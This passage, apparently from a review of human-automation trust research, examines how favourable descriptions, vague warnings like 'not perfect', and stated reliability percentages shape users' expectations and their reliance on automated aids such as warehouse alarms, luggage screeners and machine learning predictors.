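These figures are average compliance. Participants in the groups with misses had good reason to comply, since their alarms were always right, even in the fourth block. Participants in the groups with false alarms gradually learned to check, though their compliance hardly changed when the system's error rate rose from 10% to 40%.

They did not similarly learn when to rely on the system's silences. In the first block, younger adults relied on the system during 32.0% of silences if it gave only false alarms and 30.6% if it made only misses. People whose system never missed a full truck thus still checked during about two-thirds of its silences. Reliance during silences did not differ significantly between the two versions in any block, for either age group. Mayer and colleagues conclude that people learn from what happens when an alarm sounds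 but learn much less from silence. This is one form of the asymmetry between false alarms and misses that other experiments have found.

### "Expert" and "novice" labels

Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007) used a much shorter description, labelling an automated aid either "expert" or "novice". Participants used the aid to search x-ray images of luggage for hidden weapons, and it behaved the same way under both labels. According to Mayer and colleagues' summary, the label made no difference to compliance or reliance when the aid was correct 90% of the time. When it was correct 70% of the time, participants at first complied with and relied on the "expert" more, but became less willing to do so after using it.

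At 90% reliability, descriptions affected use in the warehouse but not in luggage screening. Mayer and colleagues attribute this to workload. Luggage screeners made a single yes-or-no decision, which may have left them enough attention to notice that the aid was good. Warehouse managers were busy with packages and may have had to rely on what they had heard. The descriptions also differed. Warehouse participants heard about the company, its technology and its testing, and received an explicit forecast.

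An impressive label can also make errors more damaging. In *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, Madhavan (2005) compared automated aids with human advisers, again in luggage screening. Participants depended more on "novice" automation than on "novice" humans, but when "expert" automation made errors, their compliance and reliance fell significantly relative to their use of "expert" humans. A modest label has risks too. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Madhavan notes that people using a "novice" aid in the 2007 work were probably more sensitive to easy errors, in which the aid missed something they could plainly see. Low expectations may have made them too quick to treat such an error as typical.

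People who used an aid more did not always make better decisions. In an experiment by Spain, 115 people searched simulated radar images for hidden military targets with an aid described as either an expert or a novice. The description affected trust, compliance and detection, particularly when the images were poor. People advised by the "expert" were also more likely to report targets that were not there.

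In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Madhavan compared the effects of an unpromising description with those of no description, a question the other experiments left open. Forty students screened 400 luggage images, a fifth of which contained a knife. The aid was correct 70% of the time in one half of the session and 90% in the other. One group heard only that it would have an automated aid. The other heard how the aid worked, how its makers had developed it, and that it was new and had yet to establish its credibility.

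The group with this background information trusted the aid more, despite the warning about its credibility. When the aid was 70% reliable, they agreed with it 74% of the times it reported no knife, compared with 63% for those who had heard nothing. At 90% reliability there was no significant difference. They also agreed more often when it reported a knife (62% compared with 55%), though this evidence was weaker (p = .07).

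Madhavan calls this more appropriate use, but that is only partly convincing. If the 70% reliable aid was equally accurate for bags with and without knives, about 90% of its "no knife" reports would have been right but only 37% of its "knife" reports, because only a fifth of the bags contained a knife. Agreeing more often with "no knife" would then have been an improvement, but agreeing more often with "knife" might have been a mistake. The students did not estimate the aid's reliability as a percentage, so their higher trust does not show that their expectations were more accurate.

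### Does information about errors wrongly lower use?

Mayer and colleagues advise Deere that telling new users about specific potential errors "can inappropriately decrease dependence on the system". Their evidence is that, in the first block of the warehouse experiment, dependence was more than 20 points lower among people who had heard the neutral instruction than among those who had heard the favourable description, for both younger and older adults. The researchers say that these groups expected similar reliability, and they again explain the difference by saying that people who understand errors notice more of them and underestimate the system.

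Dependence fell short of the system's reliability in every younger group. If users should leave a system that is correct 90% of the time unchecked 90% of the time, then 58% is also too low, and the best description is the one that comes nearest to removing all checks. That was the favourable description, whose readers were told that the system would make no errors. Judging descriptions by how much use they produce therefore favours a false one.

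The points in the warehouse task offer a better standard for when to check an alarm. Participants earned 100 points for dispatching a full truck and lost 200 for dispatching one too early or too late, so a mistake left them 300 points worse off. Younger adults gained 10 points for a correctly matched package and lost 10 for a wrong or late one, so they would lose at most about 20 points by taking a quick look inside a truck. It was therefore worth checking an alarm whenever the chance that it was wrong exceeded 20/300, or about 7%.

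In the version with false alarms, roughly one alarm in ten was wrong, so younger adults gained by checking every alarm. Older adults, who gained or lost 15 points per package, roughly broke even at worst by checking. In the version with misses, alarms were always right, so checking them was a waste. But nobody told participants which version they had, so it made sense for a younger adult who correctly expected 90% reliability to check until the pattern became clear. The value of checking when there was no alarm is harder to assess, because one look may come too early and each further look carries a penalty. The researchers do not report task performance for the three descriptions, so their results do not show that the neutral group lost anything by checking more.

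Members of the same team had earlier interpreted similar behaviour in nearly the opposite way. Their conference paper *Don't Let Me Down* (Mayer, Fisk and colleagues, 2006) reports a collision-alert experiment of the same design, again with favourable, unfavourable and neutral introductions. It describes the high use in the favourable group as over-reliance, and reports that only the neutral group began to adjust appropriately to the kind of error the alert made. On this account, information about errors helped people learn when to check.

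The later warehouse results lend some support to each view. Younger adults in the neutral group complied more than those in the unfavourable group in both the second and third blocks (54.63% against 46.63%, and 54.25% against 47.50%). These differences were not significant, but they do not fit the report's general statement that the neutral group used the system least. Older adults in the neutral group continued to comply about 16 to 20 percentage points less than the other two groups. Those differences were not significant either, but their persistence suggests that the instruction may have had a longer effect on older users.

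It is also uncertain whether information about errors was responsible. Either the general warning or the definitions could have increased checking. The neutral instruction also left out the company history, the account of the technology and the test results, which both other descriptions included in some form. Madhavan found that background information could increase trust and use even when it presented an aid as unproven, so the neutral group may have depended on the system less because they knew less about it. However, that effect on reliance did not appear at 90% reliability in luggage screening, so it may not explain the warehouse result.

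Separating these possibilities would take at least three more groups. One would hear only that the system may make errors, another only the definitions, and a third the full company description plus the definitions. A group that heard nothing would show whether the existing descriptions had raised or lowered use.

If the explanation that Mayer and colleagues prefer is right, people who notice and remember more errors should give a lower figure for perceived reliability. After the third block, participants wrote down how often they believed the system had been correct. Their answers could have been used to test this, but the report doesn't give them. No group heard a percentage beforehand, so the experiments cannot show whether a stated figure would have produced more accurate expectations than these descriptions did. Later experiments tested that by telling people different percentages about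 the same system.

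## General warnings such as "not perfect"

Makers and experimenters often introduce a system with only a short general warning, such as "reliable but not perfect". Taken literally, this means only that the system's reliability is below 100% but not so low that a particular user would call it unreliable.

"Not perfect" gives no figure, so users' estimates of reliability must come mostly from what they already believe. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a new alarm never errs, and otherwise expects it to be right 85% of the time. Overall, that person expects it to be right 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 85, or 89.5%, of the time. Hearing "not perfect" rules out the first possibility and lowers the expectation to 85%. Someone who already assumed the alarm would make errors learns nothing from the phrase's literal meaning.

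Users may also consider why they were warned, so the same warning can lead to different expectations depending on when they think makers issue it. Suppose a user thinks an alarm's accuracy is equally likely to be 99%, 90% or 75%, an average of 88%. If the user believes that makers warn buyers about one in five of the most accurate alarms, three in five of the middle group and all of the least accurate, a warning would reasonably lower the expectation to about 83%. If the user believes that makers put the same warning on every alarm, as AI companies do with the notices on their chatbots, the warning would give no reason to change the 88% estimate.

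### The camouflaged-soldier experiments

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies of how people's view of an automated aid changes once it makes mistakes. Students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base, and decided whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer.

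*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes how the same laboratory ran and introduced this task. Students saw about 200 slides for three-quarters of a second each, and about half of the slides contained a soldier. In one experiment, the researchers told students that a computer routine would rapidly scan each photograph for contrasts that suggested a human being. The word "present" appeared with a red circle if the routine found a likely soldier, and "absent" appeared with a green circle if it did not. This description told students roughly how the aid worked but not how often it failed.

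In three experiments published in 2002, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues tested nearly 275 students and found that, before using an automated aid, students expected it to be right about 93% of the time, compared with about 77% for a human helper. Students in the 2003 studies also considered the aid trustworthy and reliable at first. People in such experiments tend to believe that an aid will outperform them even when they have heard that it is not perfect. The warning is compatible with high expectations, because even an aid that is right 93% of the time is not perfect.

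After seeing the aid make errors, the students distrusted it, even when it was reliable. This does not show that their original expectations were far too high. Someone who expects 93% accuracy expects about 14 errors in 200 slides, while an aid that is right 90% of the time will make 20. That person could expect nearly the right number of errors and still react strongly to each one, perhaps because the aid had missed a soldier in plain view.

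Later work weakens the common interpretation of these studies, that people expect machines to be flawless and are then disappointed. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues ran an online experiment in which people judged simulated medical X-rays with a support agent described as an AI, a human expert or a human novice. People trusted the AI less than the expert and thought it less reliable, but rated it above the novice on both counts. The gap between 93% and 77% may therefore depend on what kind of human helper people imagine. Students asked about an ordinary helper on a spotting task may imagine someone no better at it than they are.

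### What students did with a better aid

Students' use of the aid depended only partly on trust. In experiments reviewed in Dzindolet and colleagues' 2001 report, students made their own decision about each slide before seeing the aid's. Afterwards, the researchers told some students how many errors they and the aid had made. The students then chose whether their reward would depend on their own decisions or the aid's in ten randomly chosen trials, with a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct decision. Of the students who learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own decisions. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

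These students had the totals for both themselves and the aid, so they did not need a general warning to know that it was fallible or a favourable description to know that it was good. Only 23% of the participants in one of the experiments justified their choice by saying that they trusted the aid less than themselves. The money at stake was also small. Over ten trials, a student who was right on 80% of slides would earn $4.00 on average, while an aid that was right on 90% would earn $4.50. Some students may have been willing to give up 50 cents to rely on their own judgement. Their refusal of the aid is therefore poor evidence that they expected it to do badly.

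The same report points out that an aid's predicted reliability matters to a decision only in comparison with another standard, such as how well the person would do alone. An aid that is right 85% of the time is useful to someone who is right on 70% of the slides with soldiers and 70% of the empty ones, but it is a poor substitute for someone who is right 95% of the time. A warning such as "not perfect" is true of both the aid and the person using it, so it doesn't help with this comparison.

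### Explaining why an aid makes mistakes

In the 2003 studies by Dzindolet and colleagues, students trusted the aid more and relied on it more when they knew why it might err. This happened even when the aid's performance did not justify the extra trust.

An explanation can change how many errors a user expects or how the user interprets an error. Without an explanation, a user may take a single obvious mistake as a sign that the aid is broken. A user who knows that the aid looks for contrasts can see why it might report a man-shaped shadow or miss a soldier whose uniform matches the grass, and may regard the mistake as normal. But neither user has learned whether such mistakes happen on 5% of slides or 40%.

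Explanations are most useful when they let people recognise in advance where errors are likely. Suppose an aid is right on 90 slides out of 100, and 8 of its 10 errors fall on the 20 slides with heavy shadows. It is right on 60% of the shadowy slides and 97.5% of the rest. A user who knows this can look harder at the shadowy slides and accept the aid's answer on the others. If the errors were spread evenly, the same explanation would sound just as sensible but wouldn't help the user decide which slides to check. Even a good explanation would have been hard to use in this task, because students had less than a second to notice the shadows and look for a soldier.

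Other researchers have found a similar problem with explanations of individual recommendations. *Perfection Not Required?* (2021), a study of people using an imperfect AI code translator, cites work by Ehrlich and colleagues in which people were more likely to accept a poor recommendation when it came with a good reason. A plausible reason seems to make people more comfortable with an error, whether or not it helps them spot it.

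Warning people that an aid is "not perfect" is different from explaining why it makes mistakes. The 2003 results support giving explanations if the aim is to keep people from abandoning a good aid after its first mistakes. They do not show that a general warning alone would have the same effect, and they show that explanations can also keep people using a bad aid.

### Warned and unwarned pilots

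There is some evidence that a warning alone can soften users' reaction to errors. Mayer and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Wickens, Helleberg and Xu of how pilots manoeuvre around conflicting air traffic. After the automated system made errors, pilots who had been told from the start that it was imperfect reduced their reliance on it less than pilots who had not been told.

The warning may have worked by removing the idea that the system never fails. Suppose an unwarned pilot thinks there is an 80% chance that the system is always right and a 20% chance that it is right only 70% of the time. On average, the pilot expects it to be right 94% of the time. A single error rules out the possibility that the system is always right, so the estimate falls at once to 70%. A warned pilot who already expects some errors would not make this sudden revision.

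The delta rule, under which people move their estimate part of the way towards each new outcome, predicts a much smaller benefit. With a learning rate of 0.1, one error would lower an unwarned pilot's estimate by 9.4 points, from 94% to about 85%, and a warned pilot's by 8.5 points, from 85% to about 77%. If a warning makes a large difference, it is probably by changing what people think an error means, because lowering their starting estimate by a few points would not be enough.

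A smaller reduction in reliance is not always an improvement. Suppose warned pilots relied on the system 70% of the time before an error and 60% afterwards, while unwarned pilots went from 90% to 70%. The warned pilots' reliance would fall less, but it would be lower both before and after the error. Whether that was good would depend on how often the system was right and how serious a mistake would be. Mayer and colleagues report only the direction of the result, not the levels of reliance or any estimate of what the pilots expected. The study was also small, with 12 pilots in one experiment and 10 in another, and it mainly examined which avoidance manoeuvres pilots choose.

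Praising a system can also keep people using it after it errs. People begin to ignore an alarm that has sounded falsely several times, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Dzindolet and colleagues' 2001 report cites experiments by Bliss and colleagues in which publicising an alarm's trustworthiness reduced this effect. Because warnings of imperfection and assurances of quality can both sustain use after errors, continued use is a poor test of whether either message gave people an accurate expectation.

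### "Slightly under 100%"

Some descriptions fall between a general phrase and an exact figure. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, studied automation whose reliability depended on context. According to Du and colleagues, participants tracked a target, managed fuel and monitored gauges at the same time. The automation reset any gauge that showed an abnormal value, but it sometimes missed one, and the participant then had to step in.

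Participants heard that the automation's reliability was "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%". The figure was in effect a hit rate, the share of abnormal gauges that the automation corrected. Du and colleagues report that there seemed to be no evidence that this information improved trust or task performance, compared with a previous study whose participants had not received it.

That comparison is weak because nobody randomly assigned participants to hear the phrases or to hear nothing. The people in the two studies may have differed in skill, motivation or experience with similar tasks, and the equipment, instructions and experimenter's manner may have changed too. Any of these differences could hide a real benefit or produce a false one. Participants in the later study also learned that reliability varied with context, so a difference between the studies could have come from that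 information rather than from the wording about the rate. Even if the comparison shows no benefit, the phrases may still have had one, particularly if the groups were small.

The outcomes measured add to the difficulty. Someone may have understood "slightly under 100%" and still missed a faulty gauge because the tracking task was demanding. Averaging over a whole session could also have hidden an early benefit of the phrases. A better experiment would randomly choose which participants in a single sample receive the phrase, and ask everyone what percentage reliability they expect before the first gauge fails.

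A vague phrase can also mislead more when reliability is near 100% than when it is near 50%. One reader may take "slightly above 50%" to mean 51% and another 60%. They will expect 49 and 40 misses in every 100 faults, and both will conclude that they need to watch the gauges closely. "Slightly under 100%" could mean 99% to one reader and 95% to another. The difference is only four points, but the second reader expects five times as many misses. This matters because most makers will be describing systems with reliability near 100%.

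### What numbers readers attach to words

Psychologists have studied this problem in other fields by asking people what probability they think a word such as "likely" means. Some of the best-known work concerns the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In its 2007 report, the panel defined "very likely" as a probability above 90%, "likely" as above 66%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%.

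Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, had people read sentences from the panel's report and give the probabilities they thought were intended. Readers' answers were generally closer to 50% than the panel meant, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". The answers also varied widely between readers, partly with their views on climate change. Letting readers consult the panel's table of definitions did not solve the problem, but printing the numerical range beside the word in each sentence brought their answers closer to the official meaning.

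Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, repeated the comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages. The pull towards 50% and the benefit of printing the range both appeared across the samples, so the problem is not limited to English or to American readers.

If users of automation interpret words in the same way, they will expect too many errors from a good system. A maker may describe a system that is right 95% of the time as "very reliable", and a buyer may take that to mean 80%. The buyer would then expect four times as many errors as the system makes. In the Georgia Tech tractor experiment, people who heard that a 90% reliable alert was "very reliable but may make errors" expected it to be 77% reliable on average, which is at least consistent with this.

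The comparison has limits. The IPCC defines its terms, so researchers can say that a reader has misunderstood one. Nobody has fixed a range for "reliable" or "not perfect", so a reader who takes either phrase to mean 75% has not misread it, even if the system is right 95% of the time. Most readers will also never be able to check the claims that the climate terms describe, while users of an alarm often see its mistakes and can revise their estimate. Finally, political opinions influence what people take from a sentence about warming, but probably matter much less to what they expect from a collision alert.

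"Not perfect" also differs from the climate terms in drawing attention to failure without giving a probability. In *The directionality of verbal probability expressions* (1999), Teigen and Brun studied phrases that people associate with similar probabilities but that draw attention to opposite outcomes. People were much more willing to recommend a medical treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would help than when this was "quite uncertain", although they attached similar numbers to the two phrases.

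A warning about errors could also give people a reason to check without changing their estimates, as the Georgia Tech neutral instruction may have done. If so, a designer who rewrote the warning to reduce checking might leave users' estimates as inaccurate as before.

### Whether words are good enough

General warnings have some advantages over exact figures. Most people can understand "reliable but not perfect" without knowing what a percentage is a percentage of. Makers also often don't know a system's reliability as exactly as a single figure implies. If a maker tests an alarm on 100 events and finds it correct on 90, its long-run reliability under the same conditions could easily be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. It could also differ in a customer's building, with more dust, older wiring or less careful maintenance.

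Erev and Cohen (1990), in *Verbal versus numerical probabilities*, found that people who have to express an uncertain judgement mostly prefer words, while people who have to act on one mostly prefer numbers. Words are convenient for a system's maker because they are compatible with almost any later performance, but this is also their main disadvantage for a user who has to decide how often to check the system.

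Very few people in the tractor experiment heard the warning, but their estimates give a rough idea of how inaccurate users' expectations can be. If answers with the same average and spread followed a bell curve, only about one person in five would come within 5 points of the true figure of 90%.

A maker who is uncertain about a system's reliability has reason to give a range rather than leave numbers out. The maker in the example above could write "reliable but not perfect: in tests like these, expect it to be right between 83% and 94% of the time". The words make the message easy to grasp, and the numbers prevent one buyer from assuming 99% and another 70%. Budescu and colleagues' results suggest that readers would understand this better than the phrase alone, provided the range appeared next to the words rather than in a separate table. None of the automation experiments described here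 compared such a range with a general warning, so its effect on what users expect from an alarm remains a prediction.

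## Exact percentages, correct and incorrect

An exact percentage saves users from guessing what a phrase such as "reliable but not perfect" means in numbers. But if the maker's figure is wrong, users who accept it will be misled. The maker may have tested the system on too few events or in easier conditions than the buyer's, or may have exaggerated. Whether makers should give percentages therefore depends partly on what happens when one is wrong and how long users take to find out.

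### One system, three figures

*The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use* reports two experiments by Barg-Walkow and Rogers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, one lasting two days and the other four. Participants did two tasks at once with the help of automation that was correct 75% of the time. The researchers told one group to expect 90% reliability, another 75% and a third 60%. They measured expectations at the start, and then perceived reliability, compliance, reliance and task performance. The thesis behind this work, *Understanding the role of expectations on human responses to an automated system* (Barg-Walkow and Rogers, 2015), treats explicit statements as one of the two main ways to introduce operators to a system's reliability.

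Participants' initial expectations matched the figure they had been given. Expectations were therefore about 15 points too high in the group told 90%, accurate in the group told 75% and about 15 points too low in the group told 60%. Participants did not discount the high figure as sales talk or raise the low one towards the roughly 89% that students in the earlier Georgia Tech work expected of automation in general. Verbal descriptions had affected expectations much less predictably.

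Experience then corrected the figure that was too high much better than the one that was too low. After the first day, participants who had been told 90% gave reliability estimates that were not significantly different from the true 75%, though they may still have been a few points too high. Participants who had been told 60% were still giving estimates below 75% at the end, after two days in one experiment and four in the other. The same contrast appeared in both experiments.

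The two false figures were equally far from the truth, but understating reliability did more lasting damage to users' beliefs. Overstating it may still be more dangerous on the first day, because an operator who expects 10 errors in 100 events is underprepared when 25 occur, whereas expecting 40 only leads the operator to prepare for more errors than necessary.

### Why the low figure lasted

Part of the difference is arithmetic, because errors are stronger evidence against a high figure than correct answers are against a low one. Suppose a user is trying to decide whether a system is correct 75% of the time or 90%, as stated. Each error multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by 0.25/0.10, or 2.5, and each correct answer multiplies them by 0.75/0.90, or 0.83. Three correct answers and one error together multiply the odds by about 1.45. If the stated figure is 60%, each error multiplies the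 odds in favour of 75% by 0.625 and each correct answer by 1.25, so the same four answers multiply them by only 1.22. The table shows how these effects accumulate, starting from even odds and with exactly a quarter of the answers wrong.

| Events seen | Odds for 75% against a stated 90% | Odds for 75% against a stated 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 40 | 40 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 100 | 10,000 to 1 | 150 to 1 |

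A user who weighed the evidence perfectly would therefore discover the overstatement sooner. But that user would also have good reason to reject the 60% figure after 100 events, so too little evidence is unlikely to explain an error that lasts for days. The delta rule for revising estimates does not explain such an error any better. With a learning rate of 0.05, it reduces a 15-point error to about 2 points after 40 events, whether the initial estimate is too high or too low.

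Both calculations assume that users notice every outcome, which is hard when they have two tasks to do. Still, the groups used the automation in much the same way, so they probably had similar chances to see it fail. They more likely differed in how they interpreted or remembered what they saw.

People may also give errors too much weight, as Hutchinson and colleagues' ship-classification data suggested. Suppose one error counts for as much as one and a half correct answers. A record of 75 correct answers and 25 errors would then feel like 75 against 37.5, or 67% reliability. Someone who started at 60% would rise only to 67%, short of the correct 75%. But someone who started at 90% should also eventually fall to 67%, passing 75% on the way. The groups told 90% showed no such shortfall, so this explanation works only if they were learning so slowly that their estimates were still falling.

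Another possibility is that people find a low figure easier to believe. A maker has an obvious motive to exaggerate and little motive to understate, so a user who sees more errors than promised can easily conclude that the maker exaggerated. A user who sees fewer errors than promised may put it down to luck or assume that the failures are still to come. Researchers could test this by attributing the same false figures to an independent laboratory. If users keep believing the low figure because they think it an honest admission, they should believe the high one for just as long when it comes from a source with nothing to sell.

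Low expectations may also draw attention to failures. Participants who expect 40 errors in 100 events may watch for errors and remember them well, but overlook ordinary successes. Researchers could check this by asking participants to recall both how many errors occurred and what percentage of the time the system was correct.

A poor start may be hard to overcome, whether people are told about it or experience it themselves. In a study by Rittenberg and colleagues, participants did not regain trust when poor automation improved, although trust is not the same as an estimate of reliability.

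### Use of the system hardly changed

The stated figures moved expectations by 30 points, but Barg-Walkow and Rogers found few differences between the groups in their use of the automation, and use generally stayed the same or increased with experience. They conclude that incorrect statements about reliability do not appear to affect use.

This is unlike Mayer and colleagues' small tractor experiment, where the amounts of checking differed greatly, but closer to their warehouse results after the first block.

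People with different expectations can also have good reason to behave alike. Under the scoring in the warehouse experiment, younger adults gained by checking an alarm if there was more than about a 7% chance that it was wrong. Someone who thinks that 10% of alarms are wrong should therefore check them, and so should someone who thinks that 40% are. If checking were worthwhile only when the chance of error exceeded 25%, only the second person should check. A statement about reliability could therefore have a large effect on use in one workplace and none in another, even if everyone believed it.

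Dzindolet and colleagues had earlier obtained a similar result with true figures. In one of their experiments with camouflaged soldiers, students worked with an aid that was accurate 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, and learned its accuracy near the start. They saw the aid's answer before giving their own. The researchers calculated an error score from the students' answers and confidence. The score is, roughly, the chance that a student would rate an empty slide as more likely to contain a soldier than a slide that did contain one.

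The score was 0.27 on slides where the aid was wrong and 0.13 on slides where it was right. Unless the aid failed on harder slides, its mistakes misled students. But students did not rely more on a more reliable aid. Those with a 90% reliable aid had good reason to follow it more often than those with a 60% reliable aid followed theirs, and they had the figures they needed to know this.

Barg-Walkow and Rogers varied the stated figure but kept the system the same, whereas here both varied together. In both cases, people's use of the system changed little with the stated figure. Dzindolet and colleagues suspected that students had received the information too early, and suggested repeating it throughout the task. Du and colleagues later kept their percentages on the screen for the whole session, but they compared different kinds of percentage, so their experiment did not test whether repetition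 helps.

Knowing a system's overall accuracy sometimes helps people use it better. In a 2016 experiment by Walliser and colleagues, participants worked with four unmanned aircraft that automatically classified targets as enemy or friendly. Those who knew the overall rate of correct identification tended to use a more appropriate strategy and performed better. The figure may have been easier to act on in this task than it was for students who saw slides for less than a second.

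Operators can also develop habits that later information barely changes. In experiments by Lee and Moray, participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could easily switch each of its three subsystems between manual and automatic control, but they rarely did, even after a subsystem failed. In a workplace like that, a reliability percentage might affect operators' use of automation only if they received it before making their first choice.

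### Totals revealed after the work

People may also receive a figure after using a system, when they can weigh it against their own impression of how well the system did. In the 2002 experiments by Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, some students learned after 200 trials how many errors their aid had made, and then all the students rated its performance. Those who knew the total gave higher ratings, whether the aid was automated or human.

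If seeing a total raises people's ratings of an aid, they had been judging it more harshly without the total, perhaps more harshly than its record deserved. This fits the evidence that users who rely on experience alone underestimate imperfect automation, and it suggests that a true figure can partly offset the effect of memorable errors. But the students gave ratings, not percentages, so we can't tell whether the total made their view of the aid accurate or too generous.

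The total had another advantage over an advertised percentage, because it described the slides the student had just seen. A maker's figure always comes from other events, so users have to decide whether their own will be similar.

Higher ratings of the aid did not lead to much use of it. As the section on general warnings described, most students who learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were still staked their reward on their own decisions. Some of the reasons students wrote down had little to do with expected accuracy. Dzindolet and colleagues report that, among students whose aid had made about as many errors as they had, 71% of those who kept to their own decisions said they would earn no more by using the aid. They were right, but that gave them no reason to prefer their own decisions either. Others felt morally obliged to rely on their own work. About 17% of participants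 with an automated aid gave this reason, compared with 44% of those with a human aid.

The researchers add that people tend to overestimate their own ability. Suppose an aid is right 85% of the time, and a user is right 75% of the time but believes their own accuracy is 90%. The user can accept the aid's figure and still ignore the aid, because they don't know their own true figure. Later work by the same laboratory supports giving users both figures. Fewer students neglected the aid when they received feedback, after each trial or at the end, showing that it had outperformed them.

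### Stated and observed accuracy of a prediction model

In a much larger study, *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) compared the influence of a stated accuracy figure with that of experience. Members of the public, recruited online, predicted the outcomes of speed dates. After each prediction, they saw a machine learning model's prediction and could change their own. The researchers varied both the model's stated accuracy on held-out data (examples not used in its training) and the accuracy that participants observed.

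The model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people saw for themselves both affected trust, which the researchers measured by how often people changed their answers to agree with the model and by asking them directly. The stated accuracy had less effect once people had seen how well the model did, and the size of that effect could depend on the accuracy they saw. This agrees with Barg-Walkow and Rogers' finding that experience overrides an inflated figure. Unlike in their study, however, the stated figure did change what people did.

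Several differences between the studies could explain this. A large online sample can detect small effects that a laboratory experiment would miss. The speed-dating participants had only one task, and each time the model disagreed with them, they had to decide whether to give up their own answer. When operators have two tasks, whether they check the automation may depend on habit or spare time. Few people know how good they are at predicting speed dates, so a percentage they are given may influence them more than it would in a task whose results they can see.

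A later experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, added the model's confidence in each prediction. Stated and observed accuracy generally influenced people's willingness to follow the model more than confidence did, but confidence still affected how accurate they believed the model to be. Someone who is told an accuracy percentage and then sees a series of confident predictions may therefore form a belief about the model's accuracy that matches neither the stated percentage nor the observed accuracy.

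These results come from people judging one model on one kind of prediction. The 2019 participants also had no particular reason to care about the outcome beyond the experiment, unlike a driver or plant operator who suffers the consequences of believing a false figure.

### What a precise figure requires

Exact percentages have the advantage of precision, but they make users' expectations accurate only if the figure is true when the maker states it, it stays true where the user works, and the user believes it.

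An inexact figure can still give users more accurate expectations than a verbal warning. If users adopt whatever number they see, their expectations are off by as much as the number is. In the tractor experiment, people given the verbal warning underestimated the alert's reliability by about 13 points on average. By that rough standard, a maker could misstate the reliability by 10 points and still leave users closer to the truth than the warning did. The comparison rests on very few people, but it shows why uncertainty about the second digit is a weak reason to use words instead of a number.

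Makers cannot count on users' experience to correct larger errors in the stated figure quickly, especially for very reliable systems. Suppose a maker states 99% and the true figure is 97%. The system makes three times as many errors as promised, but users would need to see about 230 events, on average, before the evidence favoured the true figure by 20 to 1. For a 75% reliable system advertised at 90%, they would need about 32. The participants who recovered from an overstatement within a day had been given one that was unusually easy to detect.

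Deliberately understating a figure is also risky. A cautious maker might turn 90% into 80% so that nobody feels misled. Users would then expect twice as many errors as the system makes, and Barg-Walkow and Rogers' results suggest that they might keep expecting roughly that many for a long time. Barg-Walkow and Rogers advise designers to choose introductions according to the expectations, perceptions and use they want. If designers want accurate expectations, the researchers' data favour the true figure over a low one from the start, and over a high one on the first day.

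A true figure can also become false without any change in the system. Suppose a detector catches 70% of real events and correctly stays silent on 95% of non-events. If half of the events in the maker's test are real, its reliability there is 82.5%:

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 95% = 82.5%

In a building where only one event in 20 is real, it is about 94%:

0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 95% = 93.75%

The honest maker has understated the system's reliability by 11 points. For a detector with the opposite weakness, the test would overstate reliability. A detector that catches 95% of real events but stays silent on only 80% of non-events would score 87.5% in the test and about 81% in the building. Such differences arise easily because makers often need to include many real events in a test, as few would occur naturally.

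Reliability can also vary over time. Dzindolet and colleagues describe an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in which automated monitoring was correct 87.5% of the time for some participants and 56.25% for others, while for another group it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. People relied on the automation too much when its reliability was constant, even at the lower rate, and more appropriately when it varied. The researchers suggested that the changes had made people more sceptical and so more watchful.

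The average of the two levels, about 72%, would be accurate for a long session but not for any ten minutes of it. Users given this figure might also assume that performance was steady and lose the wariness that had helped them, although the experiment did not test this. A maker who knows when performance changes could give a separate figure for each condition, such as clear weather and fog.

A correct percentage is most useful to people who get no feedback. Li (2025), in *Effect of Reliability Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, cites research by Wang and colleagues in which people were insensitive to a system's reliability if they had neither an accurate description nor feedback. The students studied by Hutchinson and colleagues got feedback after every ship and could follow changes in reliability without a description. But people without feedback also cannot tell when a percentage is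 wrong. Makers should therefore take the most care over the figure for systems whose mistakes users seldom see, such as an alarm that misses events nobody else detects.

Belief is the least tested of the three requirements. Participants in a laboratory hear a percentage from a researcher who appears to have no reason to deceive them. Buyers hear it from a company trying to sell them the product, and may reasonably assume the true figure is lower. Suppose they subtract 10 points from every maker's claim. If an alarm is correct 85% of the time, buyers will expect 75% when the maker reports that figure honestly and 85% when the maker claims 95%. Honest makers would then have a reason to exaggerate too, and buyers would have a reason to subtract more.

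Users can also lose faith in an accurate figure if they happen to see several errors early on. An introduction could prepare them for this by including how much results can vary over a short run. It could also name the tester. Buyers have less reason to adjust an independent tester's figure downward, which removes the advantage of makers who exaggerate.

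## Which percentage to give: overall accuracy, detection rates or predictive values

A maker could truthfully describe the same detector as correct 54%, 69%, 74%, 87% or 92% of the time, because each percentage can cover a different set of cases. In a drone-surveillance experiment with 60 university students, Du and colleagues told one group the detector's overall accuracy and another its predictive values, meaning how often its alarms and its silences were right. They told a third group its detection rates, meaning how often it recognised real threats (the hit rate) and how often it stayed silent when there was no threat (the correct rejection rate).

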